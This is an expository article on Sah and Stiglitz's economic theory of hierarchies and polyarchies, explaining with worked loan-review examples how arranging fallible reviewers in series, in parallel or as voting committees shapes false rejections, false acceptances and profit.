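# Hierarchies and polyarchies: how the arrangement of fallible reviewers shapes an organisation's errors

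## What do economists mean by a hierarchy and a polyarchy?

Economists use the terms hierarchy and polyarchy for two ways of arranging reviewers who approve or reject projects and sometimes judge wrongly. In a hierarchy, the reviewers are arranged in series, and the organisation takes on a project only if all of them approve it. In a polyarchy, they are arranged in parallel, and the organisation takes on a project if any one of them approves it. Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz introduced the distinction in the mid-1980s, in several papers on how individuals' mistakes combine to produce the mistakes of a firm, a government or a whole economy. A reviewer can be a person, an office or an AI agent, as long as it gives a verdict and can be wrong.

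Suppose a small bank has two loan officers. Under one rule, both must approve a loan, and the second officer sees an application only if the first approves it. Under the other rule, either officer can grant a loan alone, so an applicant refused by the first can try the second. Even if the officers' judgement is the same under both rules, requiring two approvals turns away more sound borrowers, while requiring only one lets in more unsound ones. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (May 1985), Sah and Stiglitz call this kind of arrangement an "architecture". An architecture specifies who reviews what, in which order, and how the verdicts combine into one decision.

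Both forms are common outside banking. Koh (1994), in *Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making*, offers academic publishing as a polyarchy, since an author whom one journal rejects can send the paper to the next, and the authority structure of big corporations as a hierarchy. The difference can also be one of degree. An economy with very few venture capitalists is more hierarchical than one with many, as Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, observes. Sah also recalls that almost all the major office-equipment companies saw no attractive market in photocopying when it first became feasible. Xerox did see one, and in a polyarchy one is enough. (The story is a little flattering to polyarchy, because nobody remembers the poor ideas that found a lone backer in the same way.)

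### Good projects, bad projects and two kinds of error

In the simplest version of the model, every project is either good and brings a gain, or bad and brings a loss. A project is anything an organisation can accept or reject, such as a loan, an investment, a new product or a manuscript. The projects that arrive for review make up the project pool, which the economics papers call the "initial portfolio". A share α of these projects is good.

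A reviewer, or "screen" in the papers, approves a good project with probability p_G and a bad one with probability p_B. The model requires that p_G be larger than p_B and that both lie strictly between 0 and 1, so reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones, but only imperfectly. If reviewers were perfect, with p_G equal to 1 and p_B equal to 0, both arrangements would accept every good project and no bad one. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) remark in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that architecture might then cease to be a relevant issue.

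A reviewer can turn down a good project (a false rejection), which happens with probability 1 − p_G, or approve a bad one (a false acceptance), which happens with probability p_B. An organisation as a whole can make the same two errors. Sah and Stiglitz call a false rejection a Type I error and a false acceptance a Type II error. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) keeps that numbering and adds the names "omission" and "commission", but some later papers swap the numbers. The names are safer to use than the numbers because a Type I error in statistics means rejecting a true hypothesis, so the numbering depends on which hypothesis is chosen. If the hypothesis is "this project is good", turning down a good project is a Type I error. If it is "this project is bad", accepting a bad project is a Type I error.

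How much each error hurts depends on the stakes and on the pool. If a good project gains z_G and a bad one loses z_B, then Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, sum up the pool in a single ratio:

β = (1 − α) z_B / (α z_G)

The top line is the expected loss from the pool's bad projects if the organisation accepted everything, and the bottom line is the expected gain from its good ones. At β = 1 accepting everything breaks even; above 1 it loses money. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank 5 and a defaulted loan costs it 50. If half the applicants would default, β is 10, and the bank could afford to lend to all comers only if at least ten in every eleven would repay. (Koh's β runs the other way, so that a value above 1 marks a good pool.)

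The following numerical example is used throughout. A reviewer approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Half the projects are good, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, so β equals 1. Out of 200 projects, 100 of each kind, a single reviewer approves 80 good and 30 bad ones. If each gain or loss is one unit, the reviewer earns the organisation 50 units, compared with 100 for perfect judgement and zero for accepting everything. The reviewer's verdicts are informative but not conclusive, since 73 per cent of the approved projects are good (80 of 110), as are 22 per cent of the rejected ones (20 of 90). A second reviewer in series would review the 110 approved projects, and a second reviewer in parallel would review the 90 rejected ones.

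This reviewer is a little lenient, more prone to false acceptance than to false rejection. The balanced pool is a simplification, since Sah and Stiglitz expect unprofitable ideas to outnumber profitable ones in practice.

### Why reviewers pass on only a verdict

The whole analysis depends on the assumption that reviewers tell each other only "yes" or "no". If the bank's two officers could share everything they had learned about an applicant, they could decide as one well-informed person, and their arrangement would hardly matter.

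Suppose the officers disagree on two loan applications. On the first, one officer approves enthusiastically and the other rejects with hesitation. On the second, one approves reluctantly and the other rejects with alarm. If the officers could convey how strongly they felt, they would probably grant the first loan and refuse the second. If they convey only verdicts, each application has one approval and one rejection, and the bank needs a standing rule for split decisions. With two reviewers, the architecture is that rule, because a hierarchy refuses every split application and a polyarchy accepts every one.

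The formal model limits what reviewers tell each other, even though each sees only a single number, a noisy estimate of the project's value, and could easily report it. Sah and Stiglitz concede this in a footnote. The number stands in for the many things a person notices about a project and the prior beliefs against which that person weighs them, and they argue that nobody can pass on all the observations or fully explain the beliefs. Stiglitz (1989) described this limit in himself in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, a lecture in Vienna. He said he could not give his listeners a "dump" of what was on his brain, and always sensed that he understood a subject better than he could explain it. Communication also introduces errors.

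Talking also takes time. If each member of a group of n needs r minutes to explain what they know, a meeting where everyone listens at once takes nr minutes, while one-to-one conversations take nr(n − 1) minutes in total. For five reviewers who need ten minutes each, that is 50 minutes for the meeting and 200 for the conversations. Sah and Stiglitz think it makes little difference to the model whether the bottleneck is in explaining information or absorbing it.

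Reviewers in real organisations tell each other more than yes or no. They write memos, attach conditions and argue in meetings. Sah and Stiglitz describe verdict-only communication as a "polar form", an extreme chosen for clarity, so the model tends to exaggerate how much architecture matters where colleagues can explain themselves well. The assumption is most realistic for unfamiliar projects. Sah points out that even experts find it hard to convey what they know about an innovative proposal, because they share few past cases against which to calibrate their opinions.

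### The other assumptions

All the reviewers want the organisation to accept good projects and reject bad ones, and they differ only in what they believe about a given project. The theory of voting, by contrast, deals with people who want different things. The model also leaves out dishonest or careless reviewers, such as a loan officer who approves a cousin's loan or doesn't read the application. Sah and Stiglitz thought such problems mattered, but other economists were already writing about incentives at length. They wanted to show that an organisation of honest and diligent people can still perform badly, in ways that depend on its architecture.

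The reviewers are also equally able, so the same p_G and p_B describe each of them, and their errors are independent. Independence here means that, among projects of the same quality, one reviewer's verdict does not help predict another's. For example, the second reviewer approves 30 per cent of bad projects, whether or not the first approved them. Verdicts are still correlated across all projects. In the running example, a reviewer approves 55 per cent of all projects but 66 per cent of those that another reviewer has already approved, because that group contains a larger share of good ones. Two officers who trained under the same manager and trust the same credit score would violate the independence assumption.

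Finally, the error rates are fixed. A reviewer approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones in both a hierarchy and a polyarchy. This assumption is less plausible than it looks, because reviewers may adjust their standards to the arrangement. Suppose a reviewer estimates a project's worth and approves the project if the estimate exceeds a threshold (called a "reservation level" in the papers). A loan officer who knows that a colleague will check every approval has reason to set a different threshold from one whose approval is final. Sah and Stiglitz saw this problem from the start, and in the 1985 discussion paper they work out the model both with fixed error rates and with thresholds that respond to the arrangement.

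Some of the model's simplifications attract less attention. The organisation can take on any number of projects, no project affects the value of another, and no reviewer sees the same project twice. The cost of review depends only on the number of reviewers, at least in the first version. Reviewers in the polyarchy cannot tell a new project from one that a colleague has already rejected.

### Where the model came from

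Sah and Stiglitz wanted to compare market economies with bureaucratic ones. The best-known theoretical result on the subject at the time was the Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem, which says that a competitive capitalist economy and a decentralised socialist economy that uses prices are equivalent. If that is right, it may not matter much who owns the factories. Sah and Stiglitz objected that the theorem rests on models of capitalism and socialism that leave out the most important differences between them. In the traditional theory, managers look up the right technique for current prices in a book of blueprints, nobody makes mistakes, and information costs nothing.

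Stiglitz put it more bluntly a few years later, when he told the Austrian Economic Society that the theorem used an inaccurate description of market economies and an even worse one of socialist economies. He made the same complaint about Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's model, the standard mathematical account of competitive markets, in which firms settle the allocation of resources once and for all. In that model it makes no difference who holds the decision-making posts, although he noted that businessmen and even academics spend much of their time on that question.

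The alternative was to start with the errors people make in judging ideas. If one firm in a market rejects a profitable idea, another may take it up, but an idea rejected by a bureau that makes all such decisions stays unused. Unprofitable ideas also get more chances in a market. Defenders of markets had long stressed the many openings for a good project, while critics had stressed the lack of checks on incompetent decisions. Sah and Stiglitz found some truth on both sides and wanted to know when each form does better. They published the finished article, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, in the *American Economic Review* in 1986.

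Two reviewers are a very simplified picture of an economy, and the two economists claimed only that their forms were "suggestive" of markets and bureaucracies. Even in a market economy, a large firm is itself a chain of approvals. The model fits a single organisation better, and the two economists also proposed using it that way. Later writers did so. Koh studies managers who all screen projects for one firm, and Csaszar tests a model of decision-making structure on mutual funds.

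Before economists studied these arrangements, engineers working on relay circuits and reliability theory had studied how to build dependable systems out of undependable parts. Switches in series pass a current only if all of them close, while switches in parallel pass it if any one does. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge the resemblance, but they focused on the cost of adding reviewers, since even very fallible reviewers can reach near-perfect decisions if there are enough of them in the right arrangement.

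### Other meanings of the two words

In this literature, a hierarchy is a chain of approvals, not a ladder of rank as in everyday speech. Two officers of equal rank who must both sign form a hierarchy, while a director whose five deputies can each approve spending alone runs a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz call the bureaus in a hierarchy "lower" and "higher", but in their basic model swapping them would not change any project's chance of acceptance.

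An organisation's rule for accepting projects matters more than what the organisation is called. If projects go ahead unless someone objects, and one objection is enough to stop them, every reviewer must in effect consent, so the organisation accepts exactly the projects a hierarchy would. If all the reviewers must object to stop a project, it accepts the same projects as a polyarchy. A committee that requires unanimity also accepts the same projects as a hierarchy of the same size, but the hierarchy can be much cheaper to run because its later reviewers read only the files that earlier ones have passed, while every committee member reads every file.

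Some economists have used "hierarchy" to mean a central authority that can organise itself in any way it likes. A hierarchy in this sense can never do worse than a polyarchy, because it could always choose to become one. Sah and Stiglitz dismiss this point as a tautology. They also doubt that a hierarchy could imitate a polyarchy exactly, because an authority with the right to intervene is obliged to do so when the occasion arises, and must gather information to know when to intervene. The two would be equivalent only if the authority firmly committed never to intervene.

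"Polyarchy" has a different meaning in political science. Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom revived the word in 1953 from an old dictionary sense, government by many as opposed to monarchy, and used it for societies in which ordinary people have a fairly high degree of control over their leaders. Dahl (1984), in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, lists seven institutions that mark such a regime, including wide suffrage, fair elections and free expression, and counts about 40 countries that had them. Dahl and Lindblom also used the term "hierarchy", by which they meant control by leaders, and they treated the price system as a separate category, whereas Sah and Stiglitz use polyarchy to represent the market. A country with free elections can therefore be a polyarchy in Dahl's sense even if its planning ministry, which requires four signatures on every project, is a hierarchy in the economists'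 sense. Sah and Stiglitz expressly did not address whether political and economic decentralisation tend to go together.

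## With two reviewers, which arrangement makes which mistakes, and which earns more?

Suppose that two equally able reviewers err independently, and that each approves a given project with probability p. In a hierarchy, both must approve the project, so the organisation accepts it with probability p². In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a project that the first reviewer rejects goes to the second. The organisation therefore accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

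The difference between the two chances is

p(2 − p) − p² = 2p(1 − p)

This difference is also the probability of a split verdict. The first reviewer approves and the second rejects with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. Because the difference is positive for every p between 0 and 1, the polyarchy accepts more projects of every kind, good and bad. Sah and Stiglitz point out that this holds wherever the line between good and bad is drawn. They explain the result by adding a second reviewer to the first. A second firm in a polyarchy can only add to the projects the first has accepted, while a higher bureau in a hierarchy can only remove some.

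The gap in acceptance rates is widest for projects that each reviewer is as likely to approve as to reject. A hierarchy accepts these a quarter of the time and a polyarchy three quarters of the time. For projects that each reviewer approves 95 per cent of the time, the gap is less than ten percentage points.

In the running example, a single reviewer rejects 20 per cent of good projects and accepts 30 per cent of bad ones. A hierarchy raises false rejections to 36 per cent and cuts false acceptances to 9 per cent. A polyarchy cuts false rejections to 4 per cent but raises false acceptances to 51 per cent.

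Sah gives an example of a false rejection from economics itself. Two journals turned down Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, which became one of the most influential in finance. One of the two, the *Journal of Political Economy*, later published it. (Strictly, the model does not allow this rescue, because no reviewer in it sees the same project twice.)

### The value of a split verdict

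Sorting projects by the verdicts they receive helps show which arrangement earns more. The table does this for 200 projects, half of them good, assuming a good project gains one unit and a bad one loses one.

| Verdicts | Good projects | Bad projects | Net gain from accepting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 64 | 9 | 55 |
| One approves, one rejects | 32 | 42 | −10 |
| Both reject | 4 | 49 | −45 |

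Both arrangements accept the projects in the top row and refuse those in the bottom row. They differ only over the 74 projects in the middle, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy refuses. Those projects lose 10 units on balance, so the hierarchy earns 55 units (0.275 per project) and the polyarchy earns 45 (0.225 per project). A single reviewer earns 0.25 per project.

Sah and Stiglitz interpret the general result in the same way. A good project receives a split verdict with probability 2p_G(1 − p_G) and a bad one with probability 2p_B(1 − p_B). The expected value of the split projects, per project in the pool, is therefore

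2[α z_G p_G(1 − p_G) − (1 − α) z_B p_B(1 − p_B)]

and this is exactly the polyarchy's profit minus the hierarchy's. Dividing by the expected gain from good projects, α z_G, leaves a simple condition. The polyarchy earns more if

p_G(1 − p_G) > β p_B(1 − p_B)

and the hierarchy earns more if the inequality runs the other way. The ratio β sums up everything about the pool that matters to the comparison. It also appears, under the name κ, in Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*.

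With the example's reviewers, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.21 times β, so the polyarchy earns more when β is below about 0.76. If gains and losses are equal, this means more than about 57 per cent of the projects must be good. When the share of good projects rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the order reverses, with the hierarchy earning 0.348 per project, a single reviewer 0.36 and the polyarchy 0.372. The reviewers are just as accurate as before, but a split verdict is now slightly more likely to belong to a good project than to a bad one.

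The polyarchy earns more from this richer pool, even though about 26 per cent of the projects it accepts are bad, compared with 9 per cent for the hierarchy. Whatever the pool, a hierarchy of two always has a higher success rate among accepted projects than a polyarchy of two with the same reviewers. An owner who judges the arrangements by the share of accepted projects that fail will therefore always prefer the hierarchy, because that measure leaves out the good projects it turned down.

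The profit condition compares the two forms only with each other. Sah and Stiglitz assume that an organisation should accept what both reviewers approve and refuse what both reject, since otherwise there would be no reason to review projects. For the example's reviewers, this holds when β is between about 0.08 and 7.1. The bank in the earlier loan example has a β of 10, which is outside this range. With these reviewers as its loan officers, it would lose 130 on every 200 applications under a hierarchy and 2,070 under a polyarchy. The hierarchy is much better, but the bank should stop lending or find better officers.

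When the two reviewers disagree, an organisation can also send the case to someone else. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie when a person and an AI system disagree.

### What the second reviewer adds

In both pools, the single reviewer's profit is exactly halfway between those of the two arrangements, because adding a second reviewer lowers the acceptance probability in a hierarchy by as much as it raises it in a polyarchy. The hierarchy's acceptance probability, p², equals p − p(1 − p), and the polyarchy's equals p + p(1 − p).

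In the example's balanced pool, the second reviewer reverses the first's decision on 16 good and 21 bad projects under either arrangement. In the hierarchy, the second reviewer receives the 80 good and 30 bad projects that the first approved, and rejects 16 of the good ones and 21 of the bad ones, which saves the organisation 5 units. In the polyarchy, the second reviewer receives the 20 good and 70 bad projects that the first rejected, and approves 80 per cent of the good ones (16) and 30 per cent of the bad ones (21), which costs the organisation 5 units.

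Leaving aside reviewing costs, an organisation gains exactly as much by adding a second reviewer in one arrangement as it loses by adding the same reviewer in the other. So unless split projects break even, a second reviewer always helps if the organisation picks the right arrangement. An organisation that adds a reviewer "to be safe" without asking which error is more expensive can end up worse off than it was with one.

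The symmetry breaks down if the organisation pays for each file reviewed, because the second reviewer's workload then matters. In the balanced pool, the hierarchy's second reviewer reads 110 files to gain 5 units, so the extra review is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.045 units per file. The first reviewer read 200 files and earned 50 units, or 0.25 per file. In the pool with 60 per cent good projects, the polyarchy's second reviewer reads 80 files to gain 2.4 units, or 0.03 per file. For reviewers of this quality and pools this close to balanced, the choice of arrangement determines whether adding a second reviewer produces a small gain or a small loss.

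### A map of where each arrangement wins

Sah and Stiglitz plot the comparison in a square, with p_G on the horizontal axis and p_B on the vertical. Each point represents a possible kind of reviewer. Only the triangle below the diagonal matters, because reviewers approve good projects more often than bad ones.

Take the balanced case first, where β equals 1. The profit condition then compares p_G(1 − p_G) with p_B(1 − p_B), and the difference between these factorises:

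p_G(1 − p_G) − p_B(1 − p_B) = (p_G − p_B)(1 − p_G − p_B)

The first factor on the right is always positive, so the second determines which arrangement earns more. The line p_G + p_B = 1 runs from the centre of the square to its bottom right-hand corner and divides the triangle into equal halves. The polyarchy earns more to the left of the line, and the hierarchy earns more to the right.

The condition p_G + p_B < 1 is the same as p_B < 1 − p_G, which means that a reviewer is less likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one. Such strict reviewers do better in a polyarchy because, in Sah's terms, a rejected project benefits more from a second chance than an approved one does from a second hurdle. The running example's reviewer has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, which sum to 1.1, so the hierarchy earns more. A stricter reviewer, who approves 70 per cent of good projects and 20 per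 cent of bad ones, has a sum of 0.9. With two such reviewers the profits are reversed, and the polyarchy earns 0.275 and the hierarchy 0.225.

When the pool is worse than balanced, the boundary becomes part of a hyperbola, arching up from the bottom left-hand corner of the square and back down to the bottom right-hand corner. The polyarchy earns more only below this curve. As the pool gets worse, the curve sinks towards the bottom edge, where reviewers never approve a bad project. At β = 2, a polyarchy can earn more only if its reviewers approve fewer than 15 per cent of bad projects, however well they recognise good ones. At β = 10, the limit is below 3 per cent.

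A better pool has the opposite effect. The curve then runs between the top and bottom corners on the right and bulges to the left. The hierarchy earns more only between the curve and the right-hand edge, where reviewers rarely reject a good project. At β = 0.5, for example, a hierarchy can earn more only if reviewers approve more than 85 per cent of good projects. Changing the size of gains or losses shifts these boundaries in the same way as changing the share of good projects, because both change β.

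In the first version of the paper, from 1984, Sah and Stiglitz say that, within a range of pools, a polyarchy does better if reviewers are tight (approve few projects) and discriminate well between good and bad projects, while a hierarchy does better if they are slack and discriminate poorly. The claim about strictness is sound, but the claim about discrimination depends on the pool. In the earlier pool, with 60 per cent good projects and equal stakes, reviewers who approve 70 per cent of good projects and 40 per cent of bad ones should form a polyarchy. Sharper reviewers, who approve 90 and 20 per cent, should form a hierarchy, because they reject so few good projects that a second chance would rescue few more.

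The 1984 abstract also calls the conditions that favour polyarchies "more plausible", but the 1985 abstract does not. The fixed-error model gives this claim only limited support. If bad ideas outnumber good ones, as Sah and Stiglitz expect, fixed error rates tend to favour the hierarchy. To overcome this, a polyarchy would need reviewers who are strict or who become stricter when the pool of ideas gets worse.

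### Projects of many different values

Real projects come in more than two kinds. Let x be a project's profit, which can be any positive or negative number, and let p(x) be the probability that a reviewer approves a project worth x. The papers call p(x) a "screening function", though "approval function" is a plainer name. p(x) rises with x, so reviewers are more likely to approve better projects.

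The hierarchy's approval function is p(x)² and the polyarchy's is p(x)(2 − p(x)). Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, describe the difference as a sideways shift in the curve, because a project has to be worth more to have an even chance of approval under unanimity, their name for the hierarchy's rule, than under a polyarchy. They also calculate the attitude to risk that would explain each organisation's choices if it were one person. In their example, two members with different tastes, neither averse to risk, consider a bet with equal chances of winning or losing 10. The organisation treats the bet like a certain loss of 2.5 under unanimity and like a certain gain of 4.4 under a polyarchy. An observer could easily mistake the voting rule's effect for a cautious or reckless corporate culture.

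Two of Sah and Stiglitz's results about acceptance hold for any rising approval function. The polyarchy accepts more projects at every level of x, and both forms accept fewer when the pool shifts from higher-value projects to lower-value ones.

Their result on the spread of the pool, by contrast, requires a linear approval function. If project quality becomes more spread out but its average stays the same, the polyarchy accepts fewer projects and the hierarchy accepts more. For example, if a reviewer approves every project with probability 0.5, the hierarchy accepts 25 per cent of them and the polyarchy 75 per cent. If half the projects now improve, so that a reviewer approves them with probability 0.7, and the other half worsen to 0.3, the hierarchy accepts 29 per cent and the polyarchy 71 per cent. When approval functions are linear, the numbers accepted change in the same way if reviewers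 discriminate more sharply between projects.

Profit is harder to predict. The polyarchy's advantage over the hierarchy is twice the average of x p(x)(1 − p(x)), and a better project does not always add more to that average. A project worth 1 that reviewers approve half the time contributes 0.25. A project worth 1.5 that they approve 90 per cent of the time contributes only 0.135, because the hierarchy will probably accept it too. For a general approval function, Sah and Stiglitz therefore get clear answers only when all projects are worth close to zero. Then a better pool favours the polyarchy. So does a more spread-out pool, if reviewers approve each project less than half the time.

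A linear approval function allows a complete answer. Let μ be the average value of the projects, V their variance (a measure of spread) and η their skewness, which is negative when the pool has a long tail of very bad projects. Let p̄ be the chance that a reviewer approves a project of average value, and let s be the slope of the approval function, so that a larger s means sharper discrimination. The polyarchy's profit per project minus the hierarchy's is then

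2μ[p̄(1 − p̄) − s²V] + 2sV[(1 − 2p̄) − s√V η]

For a symmetric pool with an average value of zero, both μ and η are zero, and the sign depends only on 1 − 2p̄. The polyarchy earns more if reviewers are tight (they approve the average project less than half the time), and the hierarchy earns more if they are slack. In the running example, projects are worth 1 or −1 in equal numbers, so V is 1, and a straight line through the approval rates of 0.8 and 0.3 has a slope of 0.25 and a midpoint of 0.55. These reviewers are slack, and the formula gives −0.05, the polyarchy's 0.225 minus the hierarchy's 0.275.

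The first bracket is always positive, so a higher average value favours the polyarchy, as it did with two types of project. Sah and Stiglitz also consider the pool they think most realistic, which has an average value at or below zero and no long tail of excellent projects. If reviewers are tight, the polyarchy does better relative to the hierarchy as project values spread out and as reviewers discriminate more sharply, and with enough spread it earns more than the hierarchy.

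The effect of skewness is more surprising. For a given average and spread, a longer tail of very bad projects favours the polyarchy, whereas in the model with two types, larger losses from bad projects favour the hierarchy. The results differ because, with a linear approval function, the worst projects are the easiest to recognise, so both reviewers usually reject them and split verdicts on them are rare. In the model with two types, the loss from a bad project can grow without making reviewers any less likely to approve it.

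The result on skewness can be taken only so far, because a straight line cannot describe approval probabilities over a very wide range of project values. It would eventually fall below zero or rise above one, and Sah and Stiglitz offer their linear results as approximations for functions with little curvature. If reviewers instead approved even the most ruinous projects 5 per cent of the time, a polyarchy would accept nearly 10 per cent of them and a hierarchy 0.25 per cent. If one such project could bankrupt the firm, that difference would probably outweigh everything else in the comparison.

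### Approving and vetoing

An organisation that lets projects go ahead unless someone objects can approve the same projects as a hierarchy or a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz call it a veto polyarchy if either reviewer alone can stop a project, and a veto hierarchy if both must object to stop it.

In a veto polyarchy, the first reviewer stops a project with probability 1 − p and passes it to the second with probability p. The second then stops it with probability 1 − p. The total chance of rejection is 1 − p + p(1 − p), or 1 − p², so the chance of acceptance is p², as in an ordinary hierarchy. The number of reviews is also the same. A veto hierarchy matches an ordinary polyarchy in the same way.

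Whether a rule is a hierarchy or a polyarchy therefore depends on what happens by default. Suppose that a charity requires the signatures of both its managers to start or close a programme, and that they judge new and existing programmes equally well. A new programme needs both managers' support, so the charity starts 9 per cent of the bad programmes proposed to it. An existing programme closes only if both managers want to close it, so 51 per cent of the bad ones survive a review. The rule is a hierarchy for new programmes and a polyarchy for existing ones. The charity will rarely start a bad programme but will often keep one it already runs, even though neither manager favours the status quo.

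The equivalence holds only if coordination is free. Reviewers in an ordinary polyarchy don't need to tell each other anything, since each can go ahead with whatever it approves. In a veto polyarchy, a reviewer that stops a project has to tell the others, and in a veto hierarchy, the lower reviewer has to tell the higher one which projects it wants to stop. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that if these messages are expensive, an ordinary polyarchy may have an advantage over the other forms.

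The equivalence also assumes that every reviewer responds. If a loan officer is on holiday, the missing response counts as a rejection under an approval rule and as consent under a veto rule. Suppose that each reviewer in the running example fails to respond to one project in ten, independently of its quality and of the other reviewer. An organisation that requires two approvals then accepts 52 per cent of good projects and 7 per cent of bad ones. An organisation that accepts a project unless someone vetoes it accepts 67 per cent of good projects and 14 per cent of bad ones.

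## How many reviewers should there be, and how many must approve?

Adding a second reviewer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but adding a third makes it possible to reduce both. In the running example, if three reviewers vote and two approvals are enough, false rejections fall from 20 per cent with a single reviewer to 10.4 per cent, and false acceptances fall from 30 to 21.6 per cent.

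Sah and Stiglitz worked out the general case in their 1988 paper. In their committee, n reviewers all judge every project, and the organisation accepts a project if at least k of them approve. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, independently of the others, the committee accepts it with probability

h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n reviewers approve, so the sum adds the chances of exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. If k equals n, the only term is p^n, the hierarchy's acceptance probability. If k equals 1, the sum covers every outcome except unanimous rejection, so it equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, the polyarchy's acceptance probability. The hierarchy therefore has the same acceptance rule as the strictest committee, and the polyarchy has the same rule as the most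 permissive one.

With three of the example's reviewers, a one-approval rule accepts 99.2 per cent of good projects and 65.7 per cent of bad ones. A two-approval rule accepts 89.6 per cent of good projects and 21.6 per cent of bad ones, and a unanimity rule accepts 51.2 per cent and 2.7 per cent.

### Why profit has a single peak

The table sorts 200 projects, half of them good, by the number of approvals they receive from three reviewers. As before, a good project gains one unit and a bad one loses one.

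| Approvals | Good projects | Bad projects | Net gain from this row | Profit if the committee accepts this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2 | 2.7 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 38.4 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 68.0 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 44.1 | −34.5 | 33.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 34.3 | −33.5 | 0 |

Lowering k by one admits one more row of projects. Each row has one fewer approval and one more rejection than the row above it, which makes its projects less likely to be good. An approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by p_G/p_B, which is 2.67 in the example, and a rejection divides them by (1 − p_B)/(1 − p_G), which is 3.5. Each row therefore has 2.67 × 3.5, or about 9.3, times as many good projects per bad one as the row below it. Once a row loses money, all the rows below it do too, so profit rises as k falls until the committee starts admitting rows that lose money, and then it declines.

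The best k is therefore the smallest number of approvals for which the ratio of good to bad projects, in a balanced pool, is above β. This ratio is 0.22 in the row with one approval and 2.03 in the row with two, so two of three is the best rule for any β between about 0.22 and 2.03. Above 2.03 the committee should require unanimity, and below 0.22 it should accept on a single approval. If β is outside the range from 0.02 to 19, even a unanimous verdict cannot change the decision, so three reviewers are a waste of money.

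Unanimity among three earns only 48.5 units here, less than two reviewers in series (55) and slightly less than one reviewer alone (50).

### When a majority is the right requirement

Sah and Stiglitz prove that majority rule is best if reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and β equals 1. An approval and a rejection are then equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so the side with more votes should win. The committee should require no more than a majority if the pool is better than balanced and the reviewers are strict, and at least a majority if the pool is worse than balanced and the reviewers are lenient. If the pool is good but the reviewers are lenient, or the reverse, the two effects conflict and the best threshold depends on how strong each effect is.

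An exact formula exists. Koh (2004), in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, derives one that, in this notation, makes the best k the smallest whole number that is at least

[n ln b + ln β] / (ln a + ln b)

where a = p_G/p_B measures the evidence in an approval and b = (1 − p_B)/(1 − p_G) the evidence in a rejection.

A worse pool raises β and therefore k, because a committee facing many or very costly bad projects needs stronger evidence before it accepts any project. But the effect is modest, since for the example's reviewers β has to grow about ninefold before the committee needs one more approval, whether it has three members or thirty.

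More accurate reviewers make the pool matter even less, because both a and b grow. Suppose that β is 10 and that nine reviewers are equally accurate on good and bad projects. The committee should require eight approvals if they are right 60 per cent of the time, but only six if they are right 80 per cent of the time. With a good pool, where the best rule requires less than a majority, more accurate reviewers raise the requirement towards a majority.

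The required number of approvals also grows with the committee, though more slowly. Suppose a fourth reviewer joins the two-of-three committee. If two approvals are still enough, every project has one more chance to win a vote, and false acceptances rise from 21.6 to 34.8 per cent. If the committee requires three, false acceptances fall to 8.4 per cent, but the share of good projects it accepts also falls, from 89.6 to 81.9 per cent. Keeping k fixed loosens the standard and raising it by one tightens it, so over many additions the best k rises by an average of between zero and one per new member. In the formula, this average is ln b/(ln a + ln b), or 0.56 for the example's reviewers.

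If the two error rates are equal, the best number of required approvals rises by exactly one half for each added member, which Sah and Stiglitz call the "marginal majority rule". It rises by more than half for lenient reviewers because their approvals are weaker evidence than their rejections. As a committee of these reviewers grows from one to nine members in a balanced pool, the best number of required approvals is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6. A bare majority is right for three, five and seven members, but a committee of nine should require six approvals, one more than a bare majority.

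### What another member is worth

If reviews cost nothing, a committee should grow without limit, because its decisions approach perfection as long as the required share of approvals, k/n, stays between p_B and p_G. The Moore-Shannon theorem, known to engineers, reaches the same result in a more elaborate way, by nesting committees within committees. The example shows how the gains from adding reviewers taper off.

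| Members | Best k | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Profit per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 3 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 0.39 |
| 7 | 4 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 0.42 |
| 9 | 6 | 91.4% | 2.5% | 0.44 |

Perfect judgement would earn 0.5. Going from one member to three adds about 0.045 per extra review, and going from three to five adds about 0.025. If a review costs 0.03, the committee should have three members. Sah and Stiglitz find that when members are more expensive, the best committee is smaller and has a lower k, though k falls by less than the number of members.

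Reviewing also takes time. Gradstein, Nitzan and Paroush (1990), in *Collective decision making and the limits on the organization's size*, treat the number of decision makers, their quality and the time they need as inputs to a decision, much as labour and machines are inputs to a product. They conclude that the cost of these inputs limits an organisation's size even if it can hire managers in a perfect market.

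Larger committees also give each member less say. A member of the two-of-three committee decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, which happens for 37 per cent of projects. A member of the three-of-five committee decides it for 21 per cent. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that this may be one reason why people in seemingly important posts feel powerless, since more important decisions need more approvals and each approval then counts for less.

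### Reviews in sequence

A committee of n pays for n reviews of every project, while a hierarchy stops at the first rejection. Its first reviewer reads every project, the second reads a given project with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of reviews is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + p^(n − 1) = (1 − p^n) / (1 − p)

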